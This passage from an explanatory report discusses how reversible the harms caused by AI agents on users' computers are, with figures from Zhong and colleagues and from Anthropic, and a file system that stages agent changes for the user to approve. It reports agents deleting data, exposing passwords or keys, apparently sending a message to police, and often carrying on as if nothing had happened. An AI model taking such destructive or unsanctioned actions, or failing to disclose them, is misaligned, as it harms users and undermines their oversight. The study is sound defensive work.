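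Reversibility is just as hard to predict from the action. Among Zhong and colleagues' cases with a known outcome, victims could recover easily in 31% and with substantial effort in 29%, and the loss was permanent in 40%. The 40% is a share of reported harm, so it does not conflict with Anthropic's 0.8%, which is a share of all actions. Recovery depended heavily on whether the user had a backup. The same deletion can therefore be a nuisance on one computer and a permanent loss on another, and a label attached to the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

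Recovery also requires someone to notice the harm. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but about 10% found it only later, and 8% remained unaware until researchers pointed it out. These last cases typically involved stolen passwords or keys, where the loss grows until someone changes them.

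One response is to make an agent's actions harmless instead of predicting whether they are. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the unintended actions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the user reviews the actual changes. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The method does not work for actions that cannot be undone, such as reading a password or sending a message to the police. Agents therefore still need the user's permission to open sensitive files.
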